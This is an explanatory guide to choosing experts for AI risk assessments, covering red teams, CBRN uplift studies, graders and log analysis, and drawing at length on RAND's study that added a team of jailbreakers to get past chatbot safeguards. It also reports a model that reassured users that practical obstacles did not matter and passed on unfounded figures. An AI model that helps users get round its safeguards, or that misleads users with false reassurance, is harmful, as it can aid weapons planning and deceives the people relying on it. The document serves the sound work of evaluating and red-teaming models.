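# Staffing AI risk assessments when early results change which experts are needed

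## Why can an assessment not know in advance which experts it needs?

An AI risk assessment is a structured study of an AI model, usually before its release, that ends in a decision about whether the model's risks are acceptable. AI companies assess their own models, and government institutes and independent evaluators also run assessments. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a list of commitments that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign, divides the work into identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether to accept them. An assessment can lead a company to add safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, records that several companies did so for new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help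 novices develop biological weapons.

Part of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Much of the rest depends on a panel of experts, such as microbiologists, nuclear engineers, security researchers, and former police and intelligence officers. The organisers have to choose most of the panel before anyone knows exactly what the model can do, because arranging the experts' contracts, instructions and access to the model takes time.

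### The basic terms

A red team is a group of people who search a system for dangerous capabilities, flaws or ways to misuse it. When OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had a red team test the speech features of its GPT-4o model, the testers found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice.

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. In the simplest version, one group plans a laboratory procedure with a search engine, a second group uses a search engine and the AI system, and the organisers compare the plans. Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance as uplift, the UK's AI Safety Institute means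 gains by bad actors on harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the word for differences between versions of a model.

A threat model describes who might cause which harm, by what steps, and where AI could help. For example, one might center on a smuggler with $75,000 who wants to acquire nuclear material and move it across a border. Each step suggests what kind of expert could judge whether it would work.

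Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, which takes skill and effort. A tester who rewords a question, gives the model a search tool and lets it compute for longer may get a useful answer where the original question alone got a poor one. A low score can therefore reflect either a weak model or weak elicitation. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, that readers often cannot tell which.

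A grader is an expert who scores what participants or models produce, such as a doctor who reads a conversation with a chatbot and judges whether the chatbot's medical advice broke a safety rule.

### Five jobs for experts

Experts do five jobs in an assessment: they probe the model, write the tasks, take part as subjects, grade the results and judge the overall risk. Knowing that a panel included biologists is therefore not enough to tell whether it was adequate, because that also depends on which of these jobs the biologists did.

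Probing requires both knowledge of the subject and skill at elicitation, and one person does not always have both. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* therefore has its signatories combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk in their evaluation teams. Technical staff alone leave gaps in expertise, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes most company employees who do this work as having limited proficiency in linguistic, cultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. Experts of any kind also miss things, and *Reality Check* (2025) argues for including members of the public, who may stumble on failures and unintended uses that professional testers would not think to test.

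The people who write tasks decide what the assessment can detect, because they choose the scenario, the steps and the marks for each step. They often draw on earlier red teaming, since companies turn red teamers' prompts into automated tests. OpenAI did this for its image generator DALL-E 3 by having another model produce variations on the prompts. If no red teamer raised a subject, there would be no prompt on it to vary, so a gap in the first panel's expertise can carry over into the automated tests.

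Study subject is the one role for which expertise can disqualify someone, since an uplift study about novices needs novices. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a pre-release Amazon model covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For most of these fields, the researchers set both a minimum and a maximum level of expertise. Participants in the chemical part needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but could not have finished a degree in it. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered and 527 took part. Other threat models need other subjects. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that a threat model about groups or institutions calls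 for studying people in groups. It also predicts that most laboratory studies will in practice recruit college students, who tend to be motivated and already familiar with AI. Results from such students may not carry over to people who have rarely used a chatbot.

The same Amazon study gives the clearest measured case of a panel that could suit one purpose but not another. Gupta and colleagues used two pools of graders. Most of the 46 technical experts had or were finishing doctorates in the relevant science, or had worked on such weapons or in nuclear reactors. The 32 operational experts knew terrorism and organised crime from research or from careers in the military, intelligence or police. Both pools scored the attack plans without knowing which ones a model had helped to write. For chemical weapons, the technical graders' scores showed no uplift, but the operational graders' scores showed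 that plans improved when participants revised them with the model, by an amount close to the study's threshold for material uplift. A panel of chemists alone would have missed this improvement.

Judging overall risk requires another kind of knowledge, because the danger depends on things outside the model. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) gives the example of a hacker with access to a language model. The hacker's gain depends on their existing skill, how they use the model, and the network they attack. Testers who have only the model can imitate the first two but learn nothing about the network. Gupta and colleagues face a similar problem when they combine their grades, because they consider technical help more important for chemical and biological weapons and operational help more important for nuclear smuggling. Someone with the relevant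 background has to decide that weighting, since it can't be derived from the scores.

### The circle

The organisers of an assessment start with a guess about what the model can do. They write a threat model based on that guess and use the threat model to decide which experts to recruit. Only the results of those experts' tests can show whether the guess was right. If it was wrong, the experts may well lack the knowledge to notice, since people mostly look for things they know about and can recognise.

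*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2024) describes four steps, the first of which is deciding who will be on the red team. The later steps are choosing which version of the model the testers will see, writing their instructions and turning their findings into evaluations. OpenAI chooses the testers using threat modelling, which draws on early test results, where the developers expect improvement, past problems with content and the likely uses of the system. Staff inside the company generally set the initial priorities because they see the early results first. Outside experts then help to "further specify or broaden the areas of testing", using their own expertise or findings.

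Ahmad and colleagues describe OpenAI broadening the topics it first chose to test, which is different from adding people able to test the new ones. For GPT-4, the company initially prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour; for DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to experience with misinformation and with bias in images. During the GPT-4 work, red teamers discovered that the model could encrypt and decrypt text in variants of Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. This finding led OpenAI to run further evaluations of whether one model could encrypt or compress a message for another model to read. Ahmad and colleagues describe these new evaluations but do not mention new recruits.

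A company can predict some of the expertise it will need. It knows how its previous model performed, it can run cheap benchmarks before it hires anyone, and an assessment of a leading model will need biologists and security specialists whatever the early results. Other needs are harder to predict. Bengio and colleagues call the capabilities of current systems "jagged", meaning that a system can excel at hard tasks and fail at easier ones, so strength in one field is a poor guide to strength in another. In the Amazon study, the model gave material uplift for radiological weapons and none for biological ones, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks alone cannot predict such differences. Earlier controlled studies had mostly concerned biology. If Amazon had followed them and spent its whole budget on biologists, it would have found no material uplift and had no reason to test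 other fields.

A model's capability also affects how much expertise the assessors need. Ahmad and colleagues expected that as models reason better about difficult subjects, people would need more knowledge to judge the risk of what the models write. A graduate student can catch the mistakes in a poor protocol, but finding those in a nearly correct one may take someone who has done the procedure many times. The organisers cannot tell which sort they will get until the model has written some protocols.

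### How far composition shapes the findings

According to CSET, a red-teaming exercise rests on the company's predictions about how its model will affect the world. Those predictions guide the choice of testers, the scenarios they receive and the developer's later decisions. The consequences CSET lists include harms that nobody anticipated because the testing had blind spots, and exercises whose goals do not fit the testers' expertise. These claims are informed opinion rather than measurement, drawn from a December 2024 workshop with participants from universities, government and industry.

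Bengio and colleagues write that a red team's composition and instructions "can significantly influence the outcomes, including the risk surface covered", and that a failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low. Their source for the first claim is *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), which is better evidence about instructions than about people. 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a model, following instructions that assigned them a rule to break and sometimes a demographic group to target. The researchers sorted a sample of these conversations by theme, along with samples from two earlier exercises. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 797 of 3,767 conversations in the sample from the AI company Anthropic, but only 39 of 3,976 in the STAR sample. Medical topics made up 139 conversations in the Anthropic sample and 564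 in the STAR sample.

The exercises covered different risks, but they also differed in their testers, instructions and models, so comparing them does not show how much of the difference in probing comes from who is on the team. Weidinger and colleagues themselves connect the STAR themes to the instructions, and they rely on earlier work for the idea that attacks reflect the attackers' own limited experience. Team composition very plausibly matters, and the two pools of graders in the Amazon study support this for grading. Comparing the exercises does support the conclusion of Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, that the range of risks an exercise covers is "a design decision rather than a discovery".

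### Three ways to staff an assessment

An organiser who accepts that the first guess may be wrong can respond in three ways.

The simplest approach is to choose a panel of experts based on the threat model and keep the same panel to the end. Everyone can follow the same instructions and use the same scales, which makes the results easy to compare. But the assessment will miss anything the threat model left out, unless someone on the panel happens to recognise it.

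Hiring a panel broad enough from the start to cover every field that might matter quickly becomes expensive. Amazon's study needed 67 graders, some of whom served in more than one field, and it dealt only with CBRN weapons. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* specifies three further risks for signatories to consider: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Ahmad and colleagues warned that even ordinary external red teaming was too expensive for smaller organisations to do at scale. A broad panel may also still lack the right specialists. Gupta and colleagues preferred technical graders whose sub-discipline matched the weapon in the scenario, which is a narrower requirement than "a chemist".

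Staged recruitment means engaging some experts at the start and choosing the rest after seeing early results. The organisers run a short, broad round of testing, the first probe, before they fix the main assessment. They reserve money and places for experts the probe shows are missing. Someone who joins once the main work has begun is a late addition, like the extra team in a RAND study of biological attack planning published in 2024. Staging reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because the first probe's own panel can overlook things. It also takes time that a company close to a release may not have. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives 20 business days as an example of how long a public call for outside evaluators might stay open, and at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. An organiser who starts looking for a missing specialist only after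 the first results could spend as long on the search as on the testing.

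## What happened when an uplift study added a team partway through?

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest published in January 2024, tested whether language models help people plan a biological attack better than the internet alone does. Partway through, the researchers saw that participants were struggling with the models, so they added an unplanned team of people who were good at using them. The new team got the highest score in the study, but mostly by reading scientific papers.

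### The original teams and graders

Most participants worked in twelve "red cells" of three people, which played malicious groups planning an attack. The suggested mix for each cell was a strategist, at least one person with experience in biology and one with experience of language models. Three cells worked on each of four scenarios. One had only the internet, one also had a model that RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND assigned the cells at random and gave each one seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

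Two more teams, called "crimson cells", worked on the third scenario, one with each model. Their members had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. Counting the team that joined late, the study had 45 participants, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy.

Eight graders scored the plans. Four judged whether the biology was feasible, and four with security expertise judged whether the operation was feasible. Both groups used a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four of the eight came from RAND and Gryphon Scientific, which also supplied the participants. The others were a retired senior military officer, a member of a campus police department and two people who worked in biotechnology investment.

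The study's main measure was viability, the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). A plan that scores 3 on both has a viability of 3, while a plan that scores 5 on one and 1 on the other has a viability of about 2.2. Mouton and colleagues chose this measure because an attack needs both parts to work.

The graders scored the plans on their own, then met for two days using the Delphi method, a structured way of pooling expert opinion. For each plan, the grader who gave the lowest score explained their score, followed by the grader who gave the highest, and the rest added anything the two had missed. Everyone then submitted a final score.

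Red cells with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for those without one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three (p = 0.64). Cells with LLM A did slightly better than those with only the internet, and cells with LLM B did somewhat worse, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### Why RAND added a team

Participants had trouble getting useful help from the models. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of the cells using it told RAND they had resorted to ordinary internet searches. LLM B answered more readily, but only in small pieces that users had to spend time checking.

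The trouble could have been weak elicitation rather than weak models, so RAND added a "black cell" of people skilled at jailbreaking (getting a model to answer despite its safeguards). It called this addition a "study excursion". The cell's members were highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. Walsh (2024), who reviewed the study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also says RAND added the cell because some of the red cells were struggling to bypass the chatbots' safety features.

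RAND gave the black cell, whose members specialised in jailbreaking, the third scenario and LLM B. This was an odd match, because their skills would have been more useful with LLM A. The complaints about refusals mainly concerned LLM A, and the red cell already using LLM B on the third scenario said it could "easily get around" the model's safeguards.

The black cell's plan scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams. On the third scenario, the scores were as follows:

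| Team | Access | Viability (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Black cell (added late) | Internet and LLM B | 5.24 |
| Red cell | Internet only | 3.57 |
| Red cell | Internet and LLM B | 3.24 |
| Red cell | Internet and LLM A | 2.37 |
| Crimson cell | Internet and LLM A | 2.12 |
| Crimson cell | Internet and LLM B | 1.25 |

RAND's separate biological and operational scores for the bottom team imply a viability of 1.94, not 1.25. The team ranks last in the study with either figure.

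### Correcting the late score

The black cell started and finished later than the others, so only four graders scored its plan, two for each half, and the plan never went through the meeting. Mouton and colleagues point out that the meeting lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.50 on average, but they don't adjust the black cell's score.

The obvious correction is to subtract the same amount, 0.50, from the black cell's score of 5.24, which gives 4.74. Subtracting 0.50 from each of the plan's two component scores, 5.50 and 5.00, also gives 4.74. That is below the best red cell's score of 5.11, which came on the second scenario, the one the graders considered easiest biologically. On the third scenario, the black cell still leads every other team by more than a point.

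This correction is very rough. The 0.50 is an average over fourteen plans, and some may have lost much more, or nothing at all. It is also slightly too small, since RAND says only that the drop was "more than" 0.50. The black cell had the highest score, so it also had the most room to fall. Still, it was 1.67 points ahead of the next team on its scenario, so its score would have had to drop at the meeting by more than three times the average to erase that lead.

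Subtracting 0.50 also does not correct for the missing graders. One grader who is two points too generous raises the average biology score by half a point when there are four graders, but by a full point when there are two. It would be fairer to compare the black cell's score with the scores the same graders gave other plans before the meeting, but RAND published only the final scores.

Even a correction of 0.50 is more than twice the 0.22-point difference between red cells with and without a model, so how a plan was graded could affect its score more than whether the team had a model. RAND left the late team, the black cell, out of its main comparison, which covers only the twelve red cells. The black cell's grading therefore can't have affected the study's main result.

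### The wrong diagnosis

RAND had added a team of people who knew how to handle a model, and they produced the highest-scoring plan, which fit its hunch. But when Mouton and colleagues went through the chat logs and talked to the team, they found that skill at jailbreaking had not influenced its performance. The team had done well on the biology by reading the academic literature carefully and interpreting it well, and it had not relied on the model for the main operational ideas.

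RAND noticed a real problem but recruited for the wrong skill. The participants were clearly having difficulties, but these did not show which kind of expert was missing, or whether any was. It is also unclear what RAND should have looked for instead, because three people are too few to tell whether language model specialists tend to be careful readers or RAND happened to find three who were.

The logs exposed the mistake. If RAND had kept only the scores, it could easily have concluded that skilled users could get dangerous help from LLM B. A second late team with the same skills and only the internet would have tested that conclusion more directly, but it would have taken up to 240 hours of participants' time. The crimson cells also had no counterpart without a model, so nobody knows how they would have done with the internet alone.

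Adding the team was still worthwhile. Its members were good at elicitation and found little in the model that they needed, which is some evidence that poor elicitation was not hiding a dangerous capability, at least for one model and one scenario. The team's work also suggested that the red cells on that scenario had not made full use of public sources. Mouton and colleagues list the red cells' possible lack of expertise as one reason the study might have found no effect from the models.

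### Did the team matter more than the model?

Mouton and colleagues conclude from the black cell's high score and the crimson cells' low ones that a team's composition appeared to be a greater source of variability than access to a model. Walsh interprets the result the same way, writing that it "probably matters more who is on the team".

The ranking of the teams on the third scenario gives this some support. The black cell came first, followed by the three red cells and then the two crimson cells, and this order holds after the correction. If the kind of team made no difference, this would be one of 60 equally likely orders for the three kinds. But such odds mean less when someone calculates them after seeing the result, and RAND had graded the black cell differently. Without the black cell, the only remaining support is that the two crimson cells finished last out of five, which would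 happen by chance one time in ten.

The effect of the models is also uncertain. RAND estimated that the study could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting one of 0.22 would have taken ten times as many teams. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better, so a benefit of half a point would be consistent with the data. The claim that team composition mattered more than the models therefore rests on comparing three unusual teams with an imprecisely estimated average.

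The red cells all had roughly the same suggested mix of people, yet their scores ranged from 1.98 to 5.11. Some of that spread comes from differences in the scenarios' difficulty, and some may come from the models. With only one red cell for each combination of scenario and access, there is no way to separate these effects from differences between the people. Mouton and colleagues thought that members' different backgrounds, skills and focus probably explained much of the spread, and they also mention that members varied in their commitment and deadlines. If they are right, two teams with the same kinds of expert can produce very different work, so an organiser who adds "a biologist" or "a jailbreaker" can't count on a particular improvement.

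Teams seem to vary a great deal. The study is much weaker evidence about which kind of expert to add, since it had only three unusual teams, one of one kind and two of another.

Mouton and colleagues recommend using more teams in future and making their skills more alike. Elsewhere in the report, they argue for a diverse range of red teamers, because real attackers are diverse and a mixed group will find more vulnerabilities. These recommendations conflict. An experiment that compares people with and without a model needs similar teams, so that differences between people don't hide the model's effect, while a search for unknown dangers benefits from people who will try different things. RAND's late team was better suited to the search, which is another reason to keep it out of the main comparison.

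RAND's finding about the models themselves is now badly out of date, because it describes models available in summer 2023. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices a choice of 2025 models for a series of computer-based biology tasks. The novices' accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with the models. Almost 90% of the participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards. An organiser working with those models might never have seen the problem that led RAND to recruit jailbreakers.

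### A pilot that changed the model instead

Researchers at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory had a similar problem but did not change their staffing. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, describes their pilot study. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use o1, an OpenAI model. Within two attempts, four of the five with the model completed all the steps, compared with three of the five without it. The groups were far too small for this difference to show much about whether the model helped.

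The researchers had first tested the task on volunteers using a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech. The volunteers found it distracting and mostly ended up relying on text. The model also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve these problems.

The trial runs also changed the study's aims. The researchers concluded that people differed too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation for a test of statistical significance to make sense. They decided that an uplift study should instead record in detail how people use a model and where they go wrong.

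*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports no change in the experts who worked on the study. Subject-matter experts helped participants who got stuck, which kept them going but made the success rates harder to interpret. The new aim arguably called for a different kind of expert, one trained in observing how people use software, especially since the researchers were surprised by how much they learned from watching participants. The paper gives rules for how observers should behave but does not mention recruiting anyone with this training.

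Both research groups had seen people fail to get good help from a model. RAND added people during its study, which left one score hard to compare with the rest. The Los Alamos researchers changed the model before their ten participants began, so everyone in the final groups worked under the same arrangements. An organiser who runs a trial first can make changes then, without having to correct scores later.

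### How many studies report a changed panel?

Gupta and colleagues list eleven CBRN uplift studies from 2023 to 2026 that involved people, including their own for Amazon. They give the size and design of each study but not whether its staffing changed. The RAND entry lists 15 teams and a p-value of 0.64, although the p-value comes from the twelve red cells alone. The entry does not mention that one of the 15 teams joined late.

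RAND's report makes this an easy mistake. Its account of the methods introduces the black cell alongside the others and describes all fifteen teams as randomly assigned. Mouton and colleagues explain only in the results that they added the black cell in response to what they had seen.

Of four of the eleven studies (those by RAND, Los Alamos, Amazon, and Zhang and colleagues), only RAND's reports adding a team or changing its panel partway through. A fifth, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomised all 153 participants in a single batch, so no participants joined late, but graders could have. At least one of the eleven studies therefore made such a change, but five studies are too few to show how common these changes are.

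Two of these studies did make other adjustments along the way. Gupta and colleagues called in an extra grader whenever two graders' scores for the same plan differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points. They had set this rule in advance. The extra grader gave another opinion on the disputed plan but brought no new kind of expertise.

Zhang and colleagues report that they made a newly released model, Claude Opus 4, available halfway through data collection, though only 11% of participants used it. They also report stopping one set of questions early because some participants had found the questions online. They don't mention any staff changes, which is some evidence that there were none, since they would probably have reported those too.

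Reporting standards do little to reveal such changes. The STREAM standard from McCaslin and colleagues includes a checklist for benchmarks, on which companies should describe their human graders, how they graded and how far they agreed. It has no item for changes to the panel during the work, so a company could complete it without revealing that half of its graders had joined late.

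## How do early results show which expertise is missing?

RAND recruited jailbreakers after misreading why its participants were struggling. The mistake is easy to make because several problems can produce the same poor result. Suppose a tester asks a model why some laboratory cells died, and the final answer gets a low score. The model may be unable to identify the cause. It may be able to, but the tester asked a vague question or left out a photograph. The tester may have ignored a correct answer from the model. Or the tester may have submitted a good answer that the grader marked wrong.

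These problems call for different recruits, and sometimes for none. Organisers can often distinguish the problems by reading the logs, which record what the testers typed, what the model replied and which tools it used.

| Explanation | Sign in the records | Check | Whom to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do the task | Different testers and prompts lead to the same factual errors | A skilled user tries again with better tools | Nobody, or a subject expert to confirm the failure |
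| The tester cannot elicit it | Refusals, tool errors, vague questions, unused features | Run the model alone, or remove the obstacle and retry | Someone skilled with models, or an engineer |
| The tester cannot recognise a good or bad answer | A right answer appears in the log but not in the result, or an error goes unchallenged | A subject expert marks a few transcripts | A subject expert to probe or to review transcripts |
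| The grader cannot judge it | Graders disagree about the same answer, or the marking scheme rejects valid ones | Several graders score the same answers separately | A grader with closer expertise, or someone to settle the standard |

### Weak model or weak elicitation?

Faults in the test set-up take the least effort to find. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which reading the logs showed why a score was misleading. In some evaluations, tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and adding missing tools often improved performance by over 10%. An organiser who finds such faults needs an engineer, even if the failures look like a biology problem.

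Refusals are harder to spot. In a worked example from *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) ran a model ten times on each of 40 computer security challenges and got an unexpectedly low score. They read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that the model had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or given up halfway. Searching for words like "sorry" missed many refusals, because models phrase them in different ways. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading a sample that includes extreme scores, near misses and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

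No new expert is needed if the developer can supply a version of the model that rarely refuses. Anthropic did this for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published account of the tests, reports that refusals were lowering some results, so several scores come from an earlier version that lacked the usual safeguards but still refused occasionally.

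When a task has a known answer, the organiser can also give the task directly to the model. Zhang and colleagues did this alongside their study of novices. On a molecular biology test, novices using models scored 0.253, while a model working alone scored 0.492. The novices' low score was therefore a poor measure of what the models knew. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211, so human help can also improve on a model's score.

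The trial by Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, gives a more ambiguous sign of weak elicitation. Over eight weeks, 77 novices did laboratory work with the internet and AI models, and 76 with the internet alone. Of those with models, 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify the problem with an experiment. This gap is in using AI rather than in biology, which suggests recruiting someone who can show participants how to use a model. Hiring another biologist would not obviously help.

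But the gap may not have mattered much. People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells (odds ratio 0.95, where 1 means no relationship; 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52). This doesn't show that images are useless, because participants chose whether to upload them, and those in trouble may have uploaded more often. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites the 40% figure as a possible sign that participants were slow to learn to use AI, but adds that more data is needed to know whether images help. An organiser who saw the same pattern could rerun a few failed questions with photographs before hiring a trainer.

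Another part of the trial looks more like a limit of the models. In a DNA assembly task, participants with models requested their first materials sooner than the others, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. The models' answers were detailed but frequently suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. A skilled user with software for analysing DNA might have got better answers from the same models. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's capabilities that omits how the testers elicited them is a claim about only one test configuration.

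### Missed answers and missed errors

Zhang and colleagues' comparison shows that the novices got less from the models than the models could provide, but it doesn't show why. The novices may have asked poor questions, or they may have received correct answers and rejected them. About 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that some were rejecting correct answers. Searching the logs for correct answers that novices left out of their final submissions would test this directly.

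Testers can also accept bad answers, which makes a model look more useful than it is. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. The model tended to reassure users that practical obstacles were not a problem, then readily revised its plans when challenged. Users who didn't know how to challenge it missed more errors and carried them forward.

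This is a reason to have someone on the panel who can challenge the model, but it doesn't show what that person needs to know. The users who caught errors may have known more science, or they may just have been used to asking a model to show its working. To find out, an organiser could have someone with no scientific background reopen a few conversations and ask the model to recheck every figure. If the model then corrects its errors, instructing testers to request this check might replace much of the expert's work. A subject expert would still have to review the corrections, since a model that readily changes its answers when challenged may also abandon a right one. Anthropic's observation comes from pooled feedback, which doesn't count how many errors each kind of user caught.

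Whether the expert should join the conversation with the model also depends on the purpose of the assessment. In an uplift study of novices, the expert should only read the transcripts afterwards, because a novice who follows a bad plan is behaving as a real attacker might. If the purpose is to find the most the model can do, the expert should take part.

Subject knowledge can help with elicitation as well. When Anthropic's STEM Fellows, who have scientific training, probed the model, they had to draw on their expertise to frame questions that got useful answers. So a vague question in the logs doesn't prove that the panel needs an AI specialist. The organiser can ask a subject expert and an experienced model user each to rewrite the question, then see whose version gets a more useful answer.

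### When experts disagree about the score

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 model responses about mental health. They used the same instructions and a detailed scoring guide, but agreed poorly. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 means perfect agreement and people usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, the subjects where a mistake could do the most damage.

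Interviews showed that the three psychiatrists who graded the responses wanted different things from a good response. One approach put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and a third gave more weight to culture. A fourth psychiatrist would have added another opinion without settling which approach the assessment should use. Whoever is responsible for the assessment can make that decision or report the approaches separately. With so few graders, the study can't show how common each approach is among psychiatrists.

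Some disagreements between graders are easier to fix than others. One benchmark developer interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) held many training sessions where expert graders discussed their differences. This seems most likely to help when graders have misunderstood the scale. The organiser can correct for a grader who always scores a point lower than the others, but graders who rank the same answers differently probably value different things.

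Automatic grading can also be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Anthropic admits that the automatic scoring in one of its DNA design tests may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work. Fixing the scoring bug requires a programmer, and the DNA test needs a biologist who can check a sample of the results by hand.

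The most puzzling result in the system card comes from chemistry. Experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemists gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert. A third gave it a 0, meaning it provided no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search.

Anthropic gives no reason for the zero, and any of four explanations could fit. Each expert scored a scenario they had developed with the model, so the third chemist may have chosen a problem the model was bad at. They may have asked unhelpful questions or run into one of the model's occasional refusals. They may have noticed errors that the other two missed, in which case the zero is the best-informed score of the three. Or they may have had a stricter idea of what counts as textbook knowledge. The two higher scores aren't a reason to dismiss the zero, but the zero doesn't show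 that the panel needs a fourth chemist, whose score would be just as hard to interpret.

Having the chemists score each other's conversations without seeing the original scores would be more useful, and would take six extra readings. If the third chemist gives everyone's conversations a low score, the difference is in how that chemist grades or what they notice, and they can point to the errors. If all three give the third chemist's conversation a low score, the cause is the questions or the model, and another chemist can try the same problem. The organiser has a clear reason to look for another specialist only if that attempt raises a question none of the chemists can answer, and by then it knows which kind to look for.

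### How the first probe biases its own results

All these checks work on problems that appear in the logs, and which problems appear depends partly on what the organisers told the testers to do.

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 using people and 190 automated, and found that their instructions differed in thirteen ways, including length and whether they defined harm. To measure how much such differences matter, they rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI model wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, which could include itself. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

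Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%), and less often with medium-length instructions (14.9%) than with short (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%). Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31).

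The most worrying result for staffing came from tests of physical harm on GLM-5.2, the largest of the five main models. Attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only 5.3% when they named a specific harm, such as making a particular poison. The specific wording seems to have triggered the model's safeguards. An organiser who used only the specific instructions might have decided that the model was safe enough in this area and that no specialist was needed.

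The experiment has limits as a guide to human panels. The attackers were AI models, another AI model judged the results, and the attackers' expertise never varied. Broad instructions may also have produced milder harms, which the success rate would not show because it counts mild and severe harms equally. The evidence on the effects of examples and definitions comes from five original texts that also differed in other ways. The main patterns did hold when Feffer and colleagues used a stronger attacker model. Running a first probe with both broad and specific instructions takes little effort, and a large difference between the results would be a reason not to choose recruits based on either one alone.

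Practitioners describe similar blind spots. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. One had tested a government chatbot using a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms. Another said his team's discussions never went beyond its assigned keywords. Testing from a list can show that the model mishandles a listed term, but it gives the team no reason to seek an expert in a subject that isn't on the list. A third interviewee thought red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults in predictable places.

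The interviewees wanted domain experts for some tasks but not all. One argued that automated testing tools need human experts for the "cold-start", when a field has no data or earlier examples to build on. Another had worked with psychologists on an AI therapy product. The psychologists gave useful suggestions but did not know how generative AI works, and standard psychological questionnaires confused or annoyed users when they came from a chatbot. The team lacked knowledge of how patients behave with an AI system, which a psychologist or an engineer may not have. These are the impressions of a small group, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Ren and colleagues heard about the psychologists from an engineer, not from the psychologists.

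### An invented case, from log to recruit

Suppose an institute is assessing a new model's ability to help with laboratory work. In the first test, six molecular biologists ask the model to diagnose 20 failed experiments, each with notes and a photograph. A grader compares the answers with a key and marks only 6 correct, down from 11 for the previous model. Someone proposes hiring a virologist to ask better questions.

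A staff member first spends a morning reading the logs of the 14 failures. In 9 of them, the tester described the photograph in words instead of uploading it. In 2, the model refused. In the other 3, the tester uploaded the photograph, and the model gave a detailed diagnosis that the grader marked wrong because it didn't match the answer key.

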